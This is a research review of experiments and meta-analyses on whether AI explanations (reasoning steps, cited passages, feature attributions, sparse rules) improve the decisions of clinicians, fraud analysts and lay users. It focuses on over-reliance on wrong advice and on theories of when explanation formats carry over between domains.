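Radiologists over-relied less on the reasoning steps than on the list. But they followed wrong advice about as often with the steps as with a bare diagnosis, so the steps did not make errors easier to catch. They also accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was faulty than when it was sound. If they had been using the steps to check the diagnosis, faulty steps should have put some of them off. It seems more likely that they checked the diagnosis against the scan and that the steps made them more willing to accept a correct one.

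The list gives the more useful warning, because radiologists followed wrong advice at least twice as often with the list as with the steps, though the two were of similar length. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, which discourages the reader from thinking of a sixth. The model also erred on different cases in each format, and some errors may have been more tempting than others. The alien experiments carefully measured how much harder extra lines make an explanation to use, but length would not have predicted the radiologists' result.

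Radiologists had no time limit. After the researchers adjusted for decision time and the length of the texts and answers, the gain from the steps over no advice fell from 12.2 points to 4.6, so some of the benefit may have come from spending longer on each case. Radiologists found all three formats about equally helpful. GPT-4 was an old model by 2026, and Spitzer and colleagues think the list might suit a more accurate model.

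#### Citations that look like evidence

A cited passage gives the doctor something to check besides the model's own prose. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested answers with cited passages on 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. The answers came from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook before a language model replies. Physicians answered each of 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. A session was meant to take 20 to 30 minutes.

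The published counts make it possible to separate right advice from wrong.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physicians correct alone | Physicians correct after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| Wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |
| All | 736 | 71% | 83% |

After seeing the advice, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. This was a net gain, but they would have scored 87.5% by copying CORA every time.

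Participants changed their answers more often when they thought the cited passages supported CORA's answer. When they had been wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer in 93 of 121 cases if they thought at least one passage supported it, but in only 17 of 50 if they thought none did. When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if they did. Chanda and colleagues describe passages that cover the right disease or drug but lack the evidence needed to settle the question. Checking such a passage can make a reader more confident in a wrong answer.

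The gap is too wide to dismiss as chance, even with only 48 decisions. Its cause is less certain, because the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to switch may have rated the passages generously. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answer without citations, and no group that only took a second look at the question. The researchers propose pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, merely match the topic or contradict them, which would show whether the quality of the citations caused the gap.

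The overall gain also depends on how often the system is right. CORA had judged its sources sufficient for fewer than half of the original questions, and the experiment drew only from those. The same language model with CORA's search was right on 62% of open-ended questions from newer case reports, again counting only those for which it had found enough evidence. If physicians gained 16 points from right advice and lost 18 from wrong advice, as in the experiment, their net gain at that accuracy would be about 3 points instead of 12. This is a rough projection, since the newer questions had no answer options and physicians might trust a weaker system less.

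The physicians in Chanda's study answered before they saw advice and still gained a great deal from it. This is hard to reconcile with earlier research, cited by Spitzer and colleagues, in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis but did little for those who had. Medicine still has no settled rule even for when advice should appear.

### Do the clinical findings agree with each other?

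Three results allow a direct comparison of advice with an explanation and similar advice without one. The table gives the differences in percentage points, with the antidepressant scores converted to a 0–100 scale.

| Decision and explanation | Right advice or accurate model | Wrong advice or biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Antidepressants, four patient facts | +0.3 | −3.6 |
| Antidepressants, rules of thumb | −0.4 | +2.9 |
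| Chest X-rays, heatmaps | +1.5 | +2.3 |

All of these could be due to chance, as could the 0.8 points that heatmaps added for the neurosurgeons. In both imaging and drug choice, the recommendation changed decisions much more than the explanation did, but this finding doesn't help a designer much in choosing an explanation format.

The best-known example for risk scores lacks even this comparison. Five anaesthetists used records from past operations to predict which patients would run low on oxygen, and they did better with a system that showed its predictions with SHAP feature attributions. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody in that study saw the predictions without the explanations. The predictions alone could have produced the whole improvement.

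Studies do not rank explanation formats consistently. On X-rays, a box worked better than an example image when the advice was right, whereas in the nutrition study, examples worked better than ingredient lists when the advice was wrong. Fuller explanations were associated with more over-reliance among Bussone's seven clinicians. Among Spitzer's radiologists, one long format greatly increased over-reliance and another did not. No study has tested the same set of formats with the same doctors on a scan, a prescription and a risk score, so there is no established clinical ranking to compare with the results of a recipe study.

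Over-reliance is the most consistent theme. *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* (2023) compared four kinds of explanation in clinical decision support. Users found two of them easier to understand, but explanations in general could still introduce over-reliance. An experiment can detect over-reliance only if some of the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better accuracy with explained advice, but all of the advice was correct, so a format that made people accept any advice would also have looked successful.

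### Fraud analysts and the effect of realism

If formats don't rank consistently within medicine, the subject matter may not determine the result. Two experiments on fraud detection used the same company, explanation methods and three professional analysts, but reached different conclusions.

Jesus and colleagues (2021) asked fraud analysts to review online purchases with a model's fraud score and an explanation of it. They found that the scores and explanations affected how often the analysts were right, and credited the explanations with a significant gain in accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues then repeated the study under conditions closer to the analysts' jobs.

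| Feature | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of purchases that were fraudulent | 50%, by resampling | 15%, the actual rate |
| Measure of correctness | Accuracy and similar counts | Revenue lost through wrong decisions |
| Choices | Accept or reject | Accept, reject or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Dummy explanations | None | Random and irrelevant ones |
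| Purchases per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |

The first three rows list the simplifications that Amarasinghe and colleagues removed, and the last two list changes that strengthen the experiment. The team also asked the same follow-up questions in every condition and interviewed the analysts at the end.

The revenue measure penalizes some errors more than others. Under the researchers' settings, blocking a genuine $100 order costs the shop $80, which allows for the chance that the customer pays another way or never returns. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, because the shop loses the goods, repays the cardholder and may attract more fraud. A genuine order that goes through is worth $400, including the customer's future purchases. Suppose an analyst reviews nine genuine $100 orders and one fraudulent one, and makes one mistake, for an accuracy of 90%. If the mistake is blocking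 a genuine order, the shop loses 80 / 3,600, or 2.2% of the possible revenue. If it is approving the fraudulent order, the shop loses 300 / 3,600, or 8.3%.

| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per purchase | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% |
| Data and fraud score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% |
| With TreeSHAP explanation | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% |
| With TreeInterpreter explanation | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% |
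| With LIME explanation | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% |
| With random explanation | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% |
| With irrelevant explanation | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% |

TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME, all feature-attribution methods, each displayed the six inputs that mattered most. Analysts did not do significantly better on any measure of correctness with these explanations than with the fraud score alone. TreeSHAP slowed them by about 16 seconds per purchase and TreeInterpreter by about 14. The irrelevant explanations, which cited details such as the seconds on the transaction's timestamp, led to much the same decisions as the real ones.

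Analysts were more confident in their decisions with the real explanations than with the score alone, and less confident with the dummy ones. They could tell sensible explanations from silly ones, but the sensible ones did not help them decide.

The change of measure clearly mattered for the fraud score, which raised accuracy by 6 points without significantly reducing lost revenue. Accuracy is a poor guide when fraud is rare, because an analyst who approved everything would score 85%, higher than any condition in the table. But the new measure can't be the only reason the explanations' benefit disappeared, since the explanations didn't raise accuracy either. The realistic fraud rate, the option to escalate or the larger samples may have been responsible. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed them all together, so their experiment can't separate the effects.

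It would take an interaction test to confirm that the explanations' effect differed between the two experiments. The analysts also worked through the conditions in a fixed order, with TreeSHAP as the first explanation and the dummy explanations last. They may have been slow with TreeSHAP because it was new, and faster later because they had learned to ignore explanations. The two studies are still a good reason to distrust a result from a simplified task, even when the participants are professionals and the data are real.

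### Matching papers to reviewers

In the paper-matching experiment that AIhub describes, by contrast, the designers worked with an expert in peer review but used stand-in participants and a simplified task. Participants read a summary and picked the matching document from several candidates, much as a conference organiser under time pressure picks a reviewer whose past papers fit a submission. Explanations raised participants' confidence and worsened their decisions.

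The highlights failed because of what they marked, more than how they looked. They showed what had influenced the model, but the reader needed to know what distinguished the right article from the other candidates. In one example, the distinguishing detail was a passage about rising river levels, which the standard explanation methods did not visibly highlight.

The researchers then tried highlighting sentences that were similar in the two documents, without explaining the model. People made better decisions with these highlights than with the standard ones or with none. Both versions looked like coloured text to the reader, so a principle such as "highlight the important words" would cover the version that helped and the version that did harm. The principle would have to specify what the words are important *for*.

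Fraud analysts similarly asked in interviews for explanations that would direct them to the relevant part of the screen and show how the highlighted facts had related to past decisions. Both requests are more about reviewing a purchase than about how the model works.

### From vignettes to patients

Clinicians in these experiments judged written cases, stored scans or old records, so no patient's treatment depended on the answer. Spitzer and colleagues did not assess how much harm the wrong diagnoses would have done, and they leave field experiments to others. The imaging review, which also covers earlier work, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. The study it rated most rigorous was a randomised comparison of three explanation methods with 118 people, none of them experts.

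Vignettes also make errors common, which is one of the simplifications that Amarasinghe and colleagues removed. The advice was wrong in half of Bussone's cases, a third of those with a recommendation in the antidepressant study and a quarter of those in the comparison of boxes with example images. A hospital would not keep a system that failed so often. With a more accurate system, a doctor might go for days without seeing a mistake and stop looking for them, and then vignettes would understate over-reliance. Or the doctor might learn from follow-up results where the system tends to fail, and rely on it more sensibly than any vignette study could show. The fraud analysts said this kind of continuing feedback was an important difference between the experiment and their jobs.

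A hospital that already uses machine-learning advice could test whether explanations help by randomly assigning departments to see the advice with or without them, then comparing missed diagnoses, treatment changes and time per case over several months. The trial would need many patients because the explanations tested so far have changed accuracy by only a few percentage points and serious errors should be rare.

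## What the pooled studies show

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and can cover more subjects than any single experiment. Its headline figure is an average across settings, which can be positive even if the effect is harmful in some of them. A hospital that wants to borrow an explanation design from a recipe app therefore needs to know how much the effect varies between settings.

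### From the average to a new setting

Studies measure performance on different scales, so meta-analysts usually convert each result to a standardised difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If scores on a 100-question test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a standardised difference of 0.5 means one group averaged five more correct answers than the other.

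Results differ between studies partly by chance and partly because the true effect differs. Statisticians call the differences in true effect heterogeneity and describe them with two figures. Tau squared (τ²) is the variance of the true effects, and I² is the percentage of the variation in results that chance does not explain. I² doesn't show how far apart the true effects are, because very large studies have so little chance error that even small true differences produce a high I².

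A confidence interval shows how precisely we know the average. A prediction interval estimates where the true effect would fall in a new setting similar to those already studied:

average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, and t is a multiplier that is close to 2 when there are many studies.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, published enough figures for a worked example. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found that people did better with AI than alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). The standard error was about 0.054 and τ² was 0.40, so the prediction interval is

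0.64 ± 1.98 × √(0.40 + 0.054²) = 0.64 ± 1.26,

or −0.62 to 1.90. The average is clearly positive, but if the true effects follow a bell curve, people would do worse with AI than alone in about one new setting in six. Vaccaro and colleagues did not publish this interval. Their τ² appears to include differences between results from the same experiment, and leaving those out would narrow the interval to about −0.28 to 1.56, which still includes harm.

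More studies of the same kind would barely narrow the interval, because nearly all of its width comes from τ². To narrow it, researchers would have to find out what makes the effects differ. The formula also assumes that the new setting resembles the old ones, but a psychiatric clinic is not a random draw from a pool of mostly online experiments.

### What explanations add to AI advice

The 0.64 is the benefit of AI help in general. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles to isolate the contribution of explanations. Every study measured how accurately people classified cases and included a comparison group that received either no help or AI advice without explanations.

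| Comparison | Participants | Average effect | Confidence interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 86% |
| Explained advice against advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 50% |

Most of the benefit therefore came from the advice. On the 100-question test, explanations would add about one correct answer.

An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, covered only nine articles and found no statistically significant effect of explanations beyond that of AI predictions alone. Haag describes their estimate as similarly small and attributes the lack of significance to the number of articles. With three times as many articles, the effect was statistically significant but still small.

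Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias on criteria such as whether the researchers assigned people to groups at random and whether they dropped participants afterwards. Explanations added 0.05 in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Only four of the 33 studies were high-risk, but without them the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (p = 0.06). In the comparison with no help, low-risk studies had the larger effects instead.

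Haag reports neither the between-study variance (τ²) nor a prediction interval. If all 68 comparisons with advice alone were equally precise, the published figures would imply a standard deviation of true effects (τ) of about 0.22. The prediction interval would then run from −0.35 to 0.53, which means that explanations in a new setting could lead to anywhere from three or four fewer correct answers per 100 to five more.

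Much of that spread came from five unusual comparisons. When Haag removed them, I² fell to 15%, and the same rough calculation gives an interval of about −0.1 to 0.3. This makes the effect look much more predictable, but removing the most extreme results always reduces the spread. Those five comparisons are the ones a designer most needs to understand if they came from settings where explanations matter more.

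### Food and medicine in the same pool

Haag did not analyse the results by domain or by task. The pool has too few articles for much of a comparison between food and medicine, with five on food, none of them about recipes, and two on clinical decisions. Still, Haag's summaries of these seven articles suggest a difference between the two domains.

| Decision | Articles | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|
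| Is this meal's fat content above a threshold? | 1 | Better decisions than with advice alone |
| Is this mushroom safe to take home and eat? | 3 | Better decisions in all three |
| Which strawberries are rotten? | 1 | Better on hard cases, if people also saw information about the AI system's reliability and goal |
| Which neurological disorder does the patient have? | 1 | No consistent improvement |
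| How much insulin does the patient need? | 1 | No significant difference |

All five food articles used pictures, in which people can check a highlighted area for themselves, while the insulin task used facts about the patient's situation. This difference, rather than the subject matter, could be why explanations appeared to help with food but not with patients. The three mushroom articles came from overlapping teams, so they are not fully independent. If their results are right, explanations can help with food decisions that carry dangers like those in medicine, since picking the wrong mushroom can be fatal.

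The alien experiments would not have qualified for this meta-analysis. Haag excluded 15 articles because participants had to predict the model's output, and 82 because they lacked a suitable comparison group. The pooled results concern decision accuracy, so they neither support nor contradict the finding that extra lines and new concepts slow readers down.

### Who was better to begin with

Vaccaro and colleagues also found no sign that explanations mattered. People gained 0.62 from AI help with an explanation and 0.65 from help without one. This is weaker evidence than Haag's because it mostly compares separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

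The type of task did matter when the human-AI pair was compared with whichever of the two was better alone. The pair did worse than the better partner by 0.27 on decisions, but better by 0.19 on creation tasks, such as writing a text. Only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks, and the gain on them could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was significant (p = 0.006). Choosing a recipe from a list and choosing a drug from a list are both decisions, so this finding is no reason to expect them to differ, though inventing a recipe is a creation task and might differ from both.

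The partners' relative skill mattered more. When people were better than the AI system, the pair outdid both by 0.46. When the AI system was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for several subjects:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
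| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The pooled studies suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the system. If so, a skilled cook with a mediocre app may resemble a skilled doctor with a mediocre diagnostic system more than either resembles a beginner in the same field. A study that reports only whether its task involved recipes or medicine doesn't provide enough information to check this.

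The type of data has been a less reliable guide. Schemmer and colleagues found that people working with AI tended to perform better on text, and *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explanations in decision making, describes explained AI as more effective on text than on tables. In the larger 2024 analysis, AI help improved performance by 0.41 on text, compared with 0.84 on both images and numbers. The analyses made different comparisons, but the 2024 result gives designers reason to reconsider relying on an advantage for text.

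### Newer results with generative AI

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find papers and extract their results. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People again did better with AI than alone (by 0.53), but people and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (by 0.35).

This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over working alone (p = 0.002). Language models may write more useful explanations than older methods did, which would fit the large benefit that Cohen and colleagues found on law school questions. But the experiments with explanations may also have used stronger AI systems, and people gained more when the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each moderator separately, did not correct for the number of tests, and treat the results as hypotheses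 for new experiments.

The agents also record each task's domain, so the database could eventually allow the comparison missing from Haag's work. Vaccaro and colleagues hope to use the database to check whether proposed design principles hold across tasks, participants and AI systems.

Trust is a separate outcome. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, found a correlation between trust and explainability, with pronounced differences between studies. Greater trust would improve decisions only where the advice was reliable.

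### Do formats matter little, or do their effects cancel out?

Haag compared three types of explanation. Feature attribution added 0.11 to the effect of AI advice alone, similar examples added 0.07, and counterfactuals reduced it by 0.02. The differences between the types were not significant (p = 0.49).

The type of explanation may make little difference in any task, in which case a designer could choose whichever is cheapest to produce or quickest to read, for both recipes and clinical decisions. Or each type may help in some tasks and do harm in others, so that the effects cancel out in the average. A ranking of explanation types based on recipe tasks could then be badly wrong for decisions about drugs.

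The null result is also uncertain. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, the advantage of feature attribution over counterfactuals could be anything from −0.1 to almost 0.4, and the top of that range is four times the average benefit of explanations. The categories are broad, too. Haag grouped anchors, the if-then rules that Alufaisan and colleagues tested, with counterfactuals, so a single average would hide any difference between them.

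Some direct comparisons in Haag's pool suggest that the advantages of different explanation formats cancel out when results are combined. In two articles that used pictures, one of animals and objects and the other of mushrooms, examples worked better than feature attribution. In Wang and Yin's experiments, which used tables, feature importance worked best for both reoffending and forest cover, according to Haag. That would mean the best format stayed the same across two very different subjects, though the size of its benefit changed. If examples suit pictures and feature importance suits tables, pooling the two would hide both advantages. Three articles are too few to establish this, and the pattern follows the type of data more closely than the domain.

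Haag leans towards this kind of explanation, arguing that performance depends on how well the format fits the task. But large opposite effects that cancel out on average should still vary widely. If a format raised scores by 0.5 in half of all tasks and lowered them by 0.5 in the other half, the average effect would be zero, but the true effects would have a standard deviation of 0.5. The rough estimate of that standard deviation from Haag's data is 0.22, or about 0.09 without the five unusual comparisons. The pool could easily contain opposite effects of about two correct answers in 100, but large reversals can't be common in it.

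That limit applies only to accuracy, which can hide changes in behaviour. Suppose an explanation leads people to accept 10 more of every 100 recommendations from a system, whether right or wrong, on questions with two possible answers. If the system is right 80% of the time, people gain 8 correct answers and lose 2. If it is right half the time, the gains and losses cancel. The explanation is equally persuasive in both cases, but a meta-analysis of accuracy would record a 6-point benefit in the first and none in the second. Haag could not test whether the system's accuracy moderated the effect of explanations because too few studies reported it or it varied too little.

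The pooled evidence favors the view that explanation format usually has little effect on accuracy in these kinds of classification task, though there are some exceptions that nobody has explained. The evidence is much weaker on over-reliance and on doctors, who hardly appear in the pool.

### What would settle it

The clearest test would randomly assign people to the same set of explanation formats, including no explanation, on each of several tasks. If format matters little, each format's effect should be near zero on every task. If the formats' effects cancel out when the tasks are pooled, their ranking should change from task to task, and the same changes should appear when another team repeats the experiment.

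*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* reports a test of this form, which crossed four explanation conditions of varying persuasiveness with two datasets, one from a census and one about students. The conditions did not differ significantly in accuracy, and their effects showed no sign of depending on the dataset (p = 0.75). However, the published statistics imply only about 40 people per group. At that size, the margin of error on a difference between two effects is about 0.6 standard deviations, so the experiment would probably have missed a format that raised accuracy by 0.2 standard deviations on one dataset and lowered it by 0.2 on the other.

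Detecting that reversal four times out of five would take about 200 people per group. Even the smallest design, which compares one format with no explanation on two tasks, has four groups and would need about 800 people. An easier first step would be to reanalyse Haag's dataset, which is available on request, after labelling each comparison with its domain, its type of data and the accuracy of the AI system. The most informative studies would be those that tested several formats on the same task, because their rankings would not depend on differences in participants between studies.

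## Theories of what should carry over and what should not

An experiment shows which explanation formats work on the tasks it tests. To predict whether a format will work on an untested task, a designer needs a theory of why it works. Some researchers look for the reason in the limits of human memory, others in the structure of the task or in the information people lack, and some doubt that a general answer exists. These views lead to different predictions for recipes and clinical decisions.

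### Limits that every reader shares

Cooks and doctors have the same kind of working memory, the small mental store for what a person is currently thinking about. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says that people can handle only seven items at once, give or take two. Rudin gives this as a reason to prefer sparse models, which have few terms, for data in tables. The number is unsettled, since one of the two works Rudin cites for it has "The magical mystery four" in its title.

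If limited working memory is what makes complex explanations hard to use, the difficulty should carry over to any subject, and the response times in the alien experiments fit that prediction. But the limit may not matter for short explanations. *Decision making with visualizations* (Padilla, Creem-Regehr and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which people used charts of profits to judge budgets. People with less working memory did as well as those with more when they had three regions to consider, but worse when they had nine. Cutting a rule set from nine lines to three could therefore help both cooks and doctors, while cutting one from three lines to two might help neither.

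Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, tested sparse models on the graver decision of whether a vehicle approaching a military checkpoint is hostile. An earlier analysis of over 1,000 checkpoint reports from Afghanistan found that false alarms had injured or killed 204 civilians.

The experiment compared three displays that always gave the same classification, so they could differ only in ease of use. With the sparse tree, the user first checks whether the vehicle has several occupants. If it does, it counts as non-hostile and the user stops. If the driver is alone, the user checks whether the vehicle is slowing down. If it isn't, it counts as hostile, and if it is, the user looks for other signs of threat. With the complete tree, the user answers all three questions every time. The third display is a table that lists a risk level for each of the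 eight combinations of answers.

If all the answers were equally likely, the sparse tree would take 1.75 questions on average, because half the vehicles would need one question, a quarter two and a quarter three. People learned the sparse tree faster than the other displays, applied it more accurately under time pressure and remembered it better in a surprise test. This fits Lage and colleagues' expectation that a time limit would turn the delays they had measured into errors. As in the alien experiments, though, people only had to apply the rules, not judge whether they were right.

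Expertise complicates the theory, because a limit on the number of items doesn't specify how large an item can be. Most patients would have to remember breathlessness, swollen ankles and fluid on the lungs as three items, while a cardiologist may remember them as one, heart failure. A rule set with twelve such signs could overwhelm the patient but contain only four items for the cardiologist. Counting lines or terms would then overestimate the difficulty for experts, and a limit that suits home cooks could exclude detail that doctors could easily use.

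Researchers disagree about whether experts want that detail. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a review for the US standards agency, Broniatowski (2021) concludes that experts prefer to rely on the gist, a simple account of what the information means for their decision. When a "check engine" light comes on, the gist for the driver is that the car needs a mechanic, and the irregular fuel flow that triggered the light is a detail for whoever fixes the fault. Both views could be right if experts use detail to check a system and gist to act on its advice, but neither work tested this.

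Explanations take time to read even for experienced users. Feature attributions slowed the professional fraud analysts whom Amarasinghe and colleagues studied. But the theory does not predict whether the extra reading improves a decision. Among the radiologists whom Spitzer and colleagues studied, two explanations of similar length led to very different rates of over-reliance. Shared limits are a good reason to expect extra complexity to take time in both a kitchen and a clinic, but they are a poor basis for predicting which format leads to better choices.

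### Tasks that are alike under different subjects

Doshi-Velez and Kim propose using experimental results to find similarities between tasks. They imagine a table with a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method, and a score in each cell for how well people did. A computer would then search for a few hidden dimensions that account for most of the scores, much as a film service infers a customer's tastes from ratings.

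They guess that the dimensions might include the time available, the user's expertise, and whether the user needs to understand a single decision or the whole model. Another possible dimension is incompleteness, which means that the designers left something important out of their statement of the problem. For example, a clinical system might aim to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep taking the drug. A recipe app might similarly aim for good nutrition without considering whether anyone would eat the dish. Both the kind of gap and its severity could affect what users need from an explanation.

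The invented table below gives the percentage points that each format adds to correct decisions, compared with no explanation.

| Task | Short rules | Similar cases | Feature attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home cook choosing tonight's dinner | +6 | +2 | −2 |
| Chef planning next season's menu | 0 | +4 | +2 |
| Emergency doctor choosing a drug | +6 | +6 | 0 |
| Specialist planning long-term treatment | +3 | +5 | ? |

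The emergency doctor's row is the sum of the first two rows. The specialist's two known scores are half the cook's plus the chef's (3 + 0 and 1 + 4). If the same formula holds for feature attribution, the missing score is −1 + 2 = +1. The designer thus predicts a clinical result from two cheap tests on the specialist's task and a pattern found mostly in other tasks.

Researchers have to name the two patterns themselves, because the calculation does not produce names. "Hurry" and "expertise" are natural choices, since the cook is a hurried novice and the chef is an unhurried expert. But the cook and the chef also differ in how much money depends on the choice, and other pairs of patterns would reproduce the table equally well. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore expect researchers to guess what a dimension means and then test the guess in simpler experiments that vary one factor at a time.

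On this theory, a recipe result should carry over to a clinical task that is similar on the dimensions that matter, and may not carry over to another recipe task that differs on them. Time pressure is the best supported of these dimensions. In the Sim2Real study it changed which explanations worked best, and in the alien prescription task it changed whether the order of advice affected over-reliance, even though the subject matter stayed the same within each experiment. The evidence for expertise is less direct, because the two tasks Wang and Yin compared differed in ways other than how familiar people were with them.

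Nobody has tested enough combinations of task and explanation format to estimate the dimensions. Testing ten tasks, each with five formats and with no explanation, would require 60 combinations. At 200 people per combination, roughly the number needed to detect a modest reversal between two tasks, the project would need 12,000 people, many of them doctors or other professionals. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) proposes that designers first work out the relevant factors for their own task, then use them to guide the choice of method. This avoids the need for such a large project but relies on the designers to know which factors matter.

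### Matching the display to the question

Cognitive fit theory, which Iris Vessey proposed in 1991, is a narrower account of task structure. Researchers had compared graphs with tables for decades and got conflicting results. Vessey argued that neither was better in general. Graphs suit spatial questions, which require seeing relationships, and tables suit symbolic questions, which require finding a particular value. When the display matches the question, there is "no need to transform the mental representation" (Vessey, quoted in TheorizeIt's *Cognitive fit theory*). A mismatch adds mental steps, which take time and can cause errors.

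*Cognitive Fit* (Vessey and Galletta, 1991) tested the theory by showing people a year of bank deposits and withdrawals as either a graph or a table. A question such as "How much did the customer deposit in April?" requires finding a value, while "When was the gap between deposits and withdrawals growing?" requires finding a relationship. Vessey and Galletta advised designers to support the task and not to expect much benefit from giving managers the display they want.

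Subject matter plays no part in this theory. A diner checking the salt in one meal and a nurse checking the dose of one drug should both do better with a table. A graph should help both a diner checking whether their salt intake is rising and a doctor checking whether a patient's kidney function is falling.

The theory could explain why language models' prose explanations helped with written law school questions but not with visual puzzles in the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, though a different model produced each set of explanations.

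The checkpoint experiment fits the theory less well. Deciding whether one vehicle is hostile is a symbolic question, so the table should have had the advantage, but people did better with the sparse tree. The tree required fewer steps, and people using the table also had to compare the risk with a 50% threshold. Keller and colleagues build on a revised version of the theory, in which a model's size affects performance separately from its fit with the task.

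Cognitive fit theory is harder to test on AI explanations than on graphs and tables. Researchers can classify a question about bank deposits as spatial or symbolic before anyone answers it, but they have no comparable way to classify a drug choice as needing similar cases or a counterfactual. Haag uses the theory to interpret the null result for explanation type, but without a way to judge fit in advance, a researcher could explain any result as a good or bad fit.

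### Information that people lack

A format may match the question and still fail because the reader already knows everything useful in it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* sets out a way to estimate, before anyone designs an explanation, how much it could help. It starts with a benchmark, which is the average score of an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how the available data relate to the outcome and always makes the choice with the highest expected score.

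The paper illustrates this with biopsies. A doctor scores 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for one that finds none, and a value in between, here 0.5, for not doing a biopsy. Suppose 30 of 100 patients have the disease. From the records, the doctor can identify 40 high-risk patients, including all 30 who have the disease, but can't tell which of the 40 are sick.

| Decision-maker | Biopsies | Cases found | Total score |
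|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, knowing only that 30% of patients have the disease | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Doctor with the system's prediction but no explanation | 30 | 18 | 53 |
| Ideal, with full use of the records | 40 | 30 | 60 |

The records raise the ideal decision-maker's score by 10 points, from 50 to 60. The doctor has gained 3 of those points, so a perfect explanation could add 7 more. If the doctor had scored 59, it could add only 1.

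Researchers have formally proved that an explanation computed from the records and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker, who has already extracted everything relevant from them. It therefore makes sense to offer such an explanation only if people don't make full use of the data. If a doctor also knows something the records omit, such as how the patient looks, the ideal decision-maker used as the benchmark must know it too.

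The researchers applied the method to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Their decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the value available in the text, which left plenty of room for improvement. Highlighting influential words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. The explanations contained little useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The researchers say their method would have predicted this failure.

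An explanation that lacks the missing information can still help, so the prediction that it will fail may not hold. In the fake-review experiment, highlighting words at random also raised accuracy, by 7 points, although random highlights carry no information about whether a review is fake. They may have made people read more closely or trust the system more. The benchmark supports a firmer prediction when people already score close to it, because no explanation can then improve their accuracy much.

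On this account, the value of an explanation for recipes or clinical decisions depends on how much information each user would otherwise leave unused. People choosing a dish by taste know their own preferences and may gain little from an app's reasons, but they could gain a lot when estimating fat from a photograph. A drug explanation that is new to a patient could be redundant for a pharmacist.

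However, room for improvement doesn't guarantee that explanations will help. In the study by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians choosing antidepressants were far from the best possible score, and explanations still made no clear difference. Researchers can use the benchmark to rule out some unpromising projects, but not to identify which explanation people will use well.

### Explanations that people can check

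*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it helps a person verify the advice. In their main example, a system reports whether a maze has a route to the exit. Finding a route can take a long time, but if the system draws one, anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall.

A small change to the maze task removes the benefit. Suppose the maze has three exits and the system recommends the nearest. Drawing the route to that exit, as before, is no longer enough to show that the recommendation is correct, because it doesn't show that the other two exits are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit.

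Fok and Weld's survey of earlier experiments has 29 entries. In five, they judged that the explanation allowed people to verify the advice, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. Of the rest, 21 showed no such advantage, including experiments on estimating the fat in food and treating sepsis, and three showed it even without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already available, which makes it easier to find a match between verifiability and better performance.

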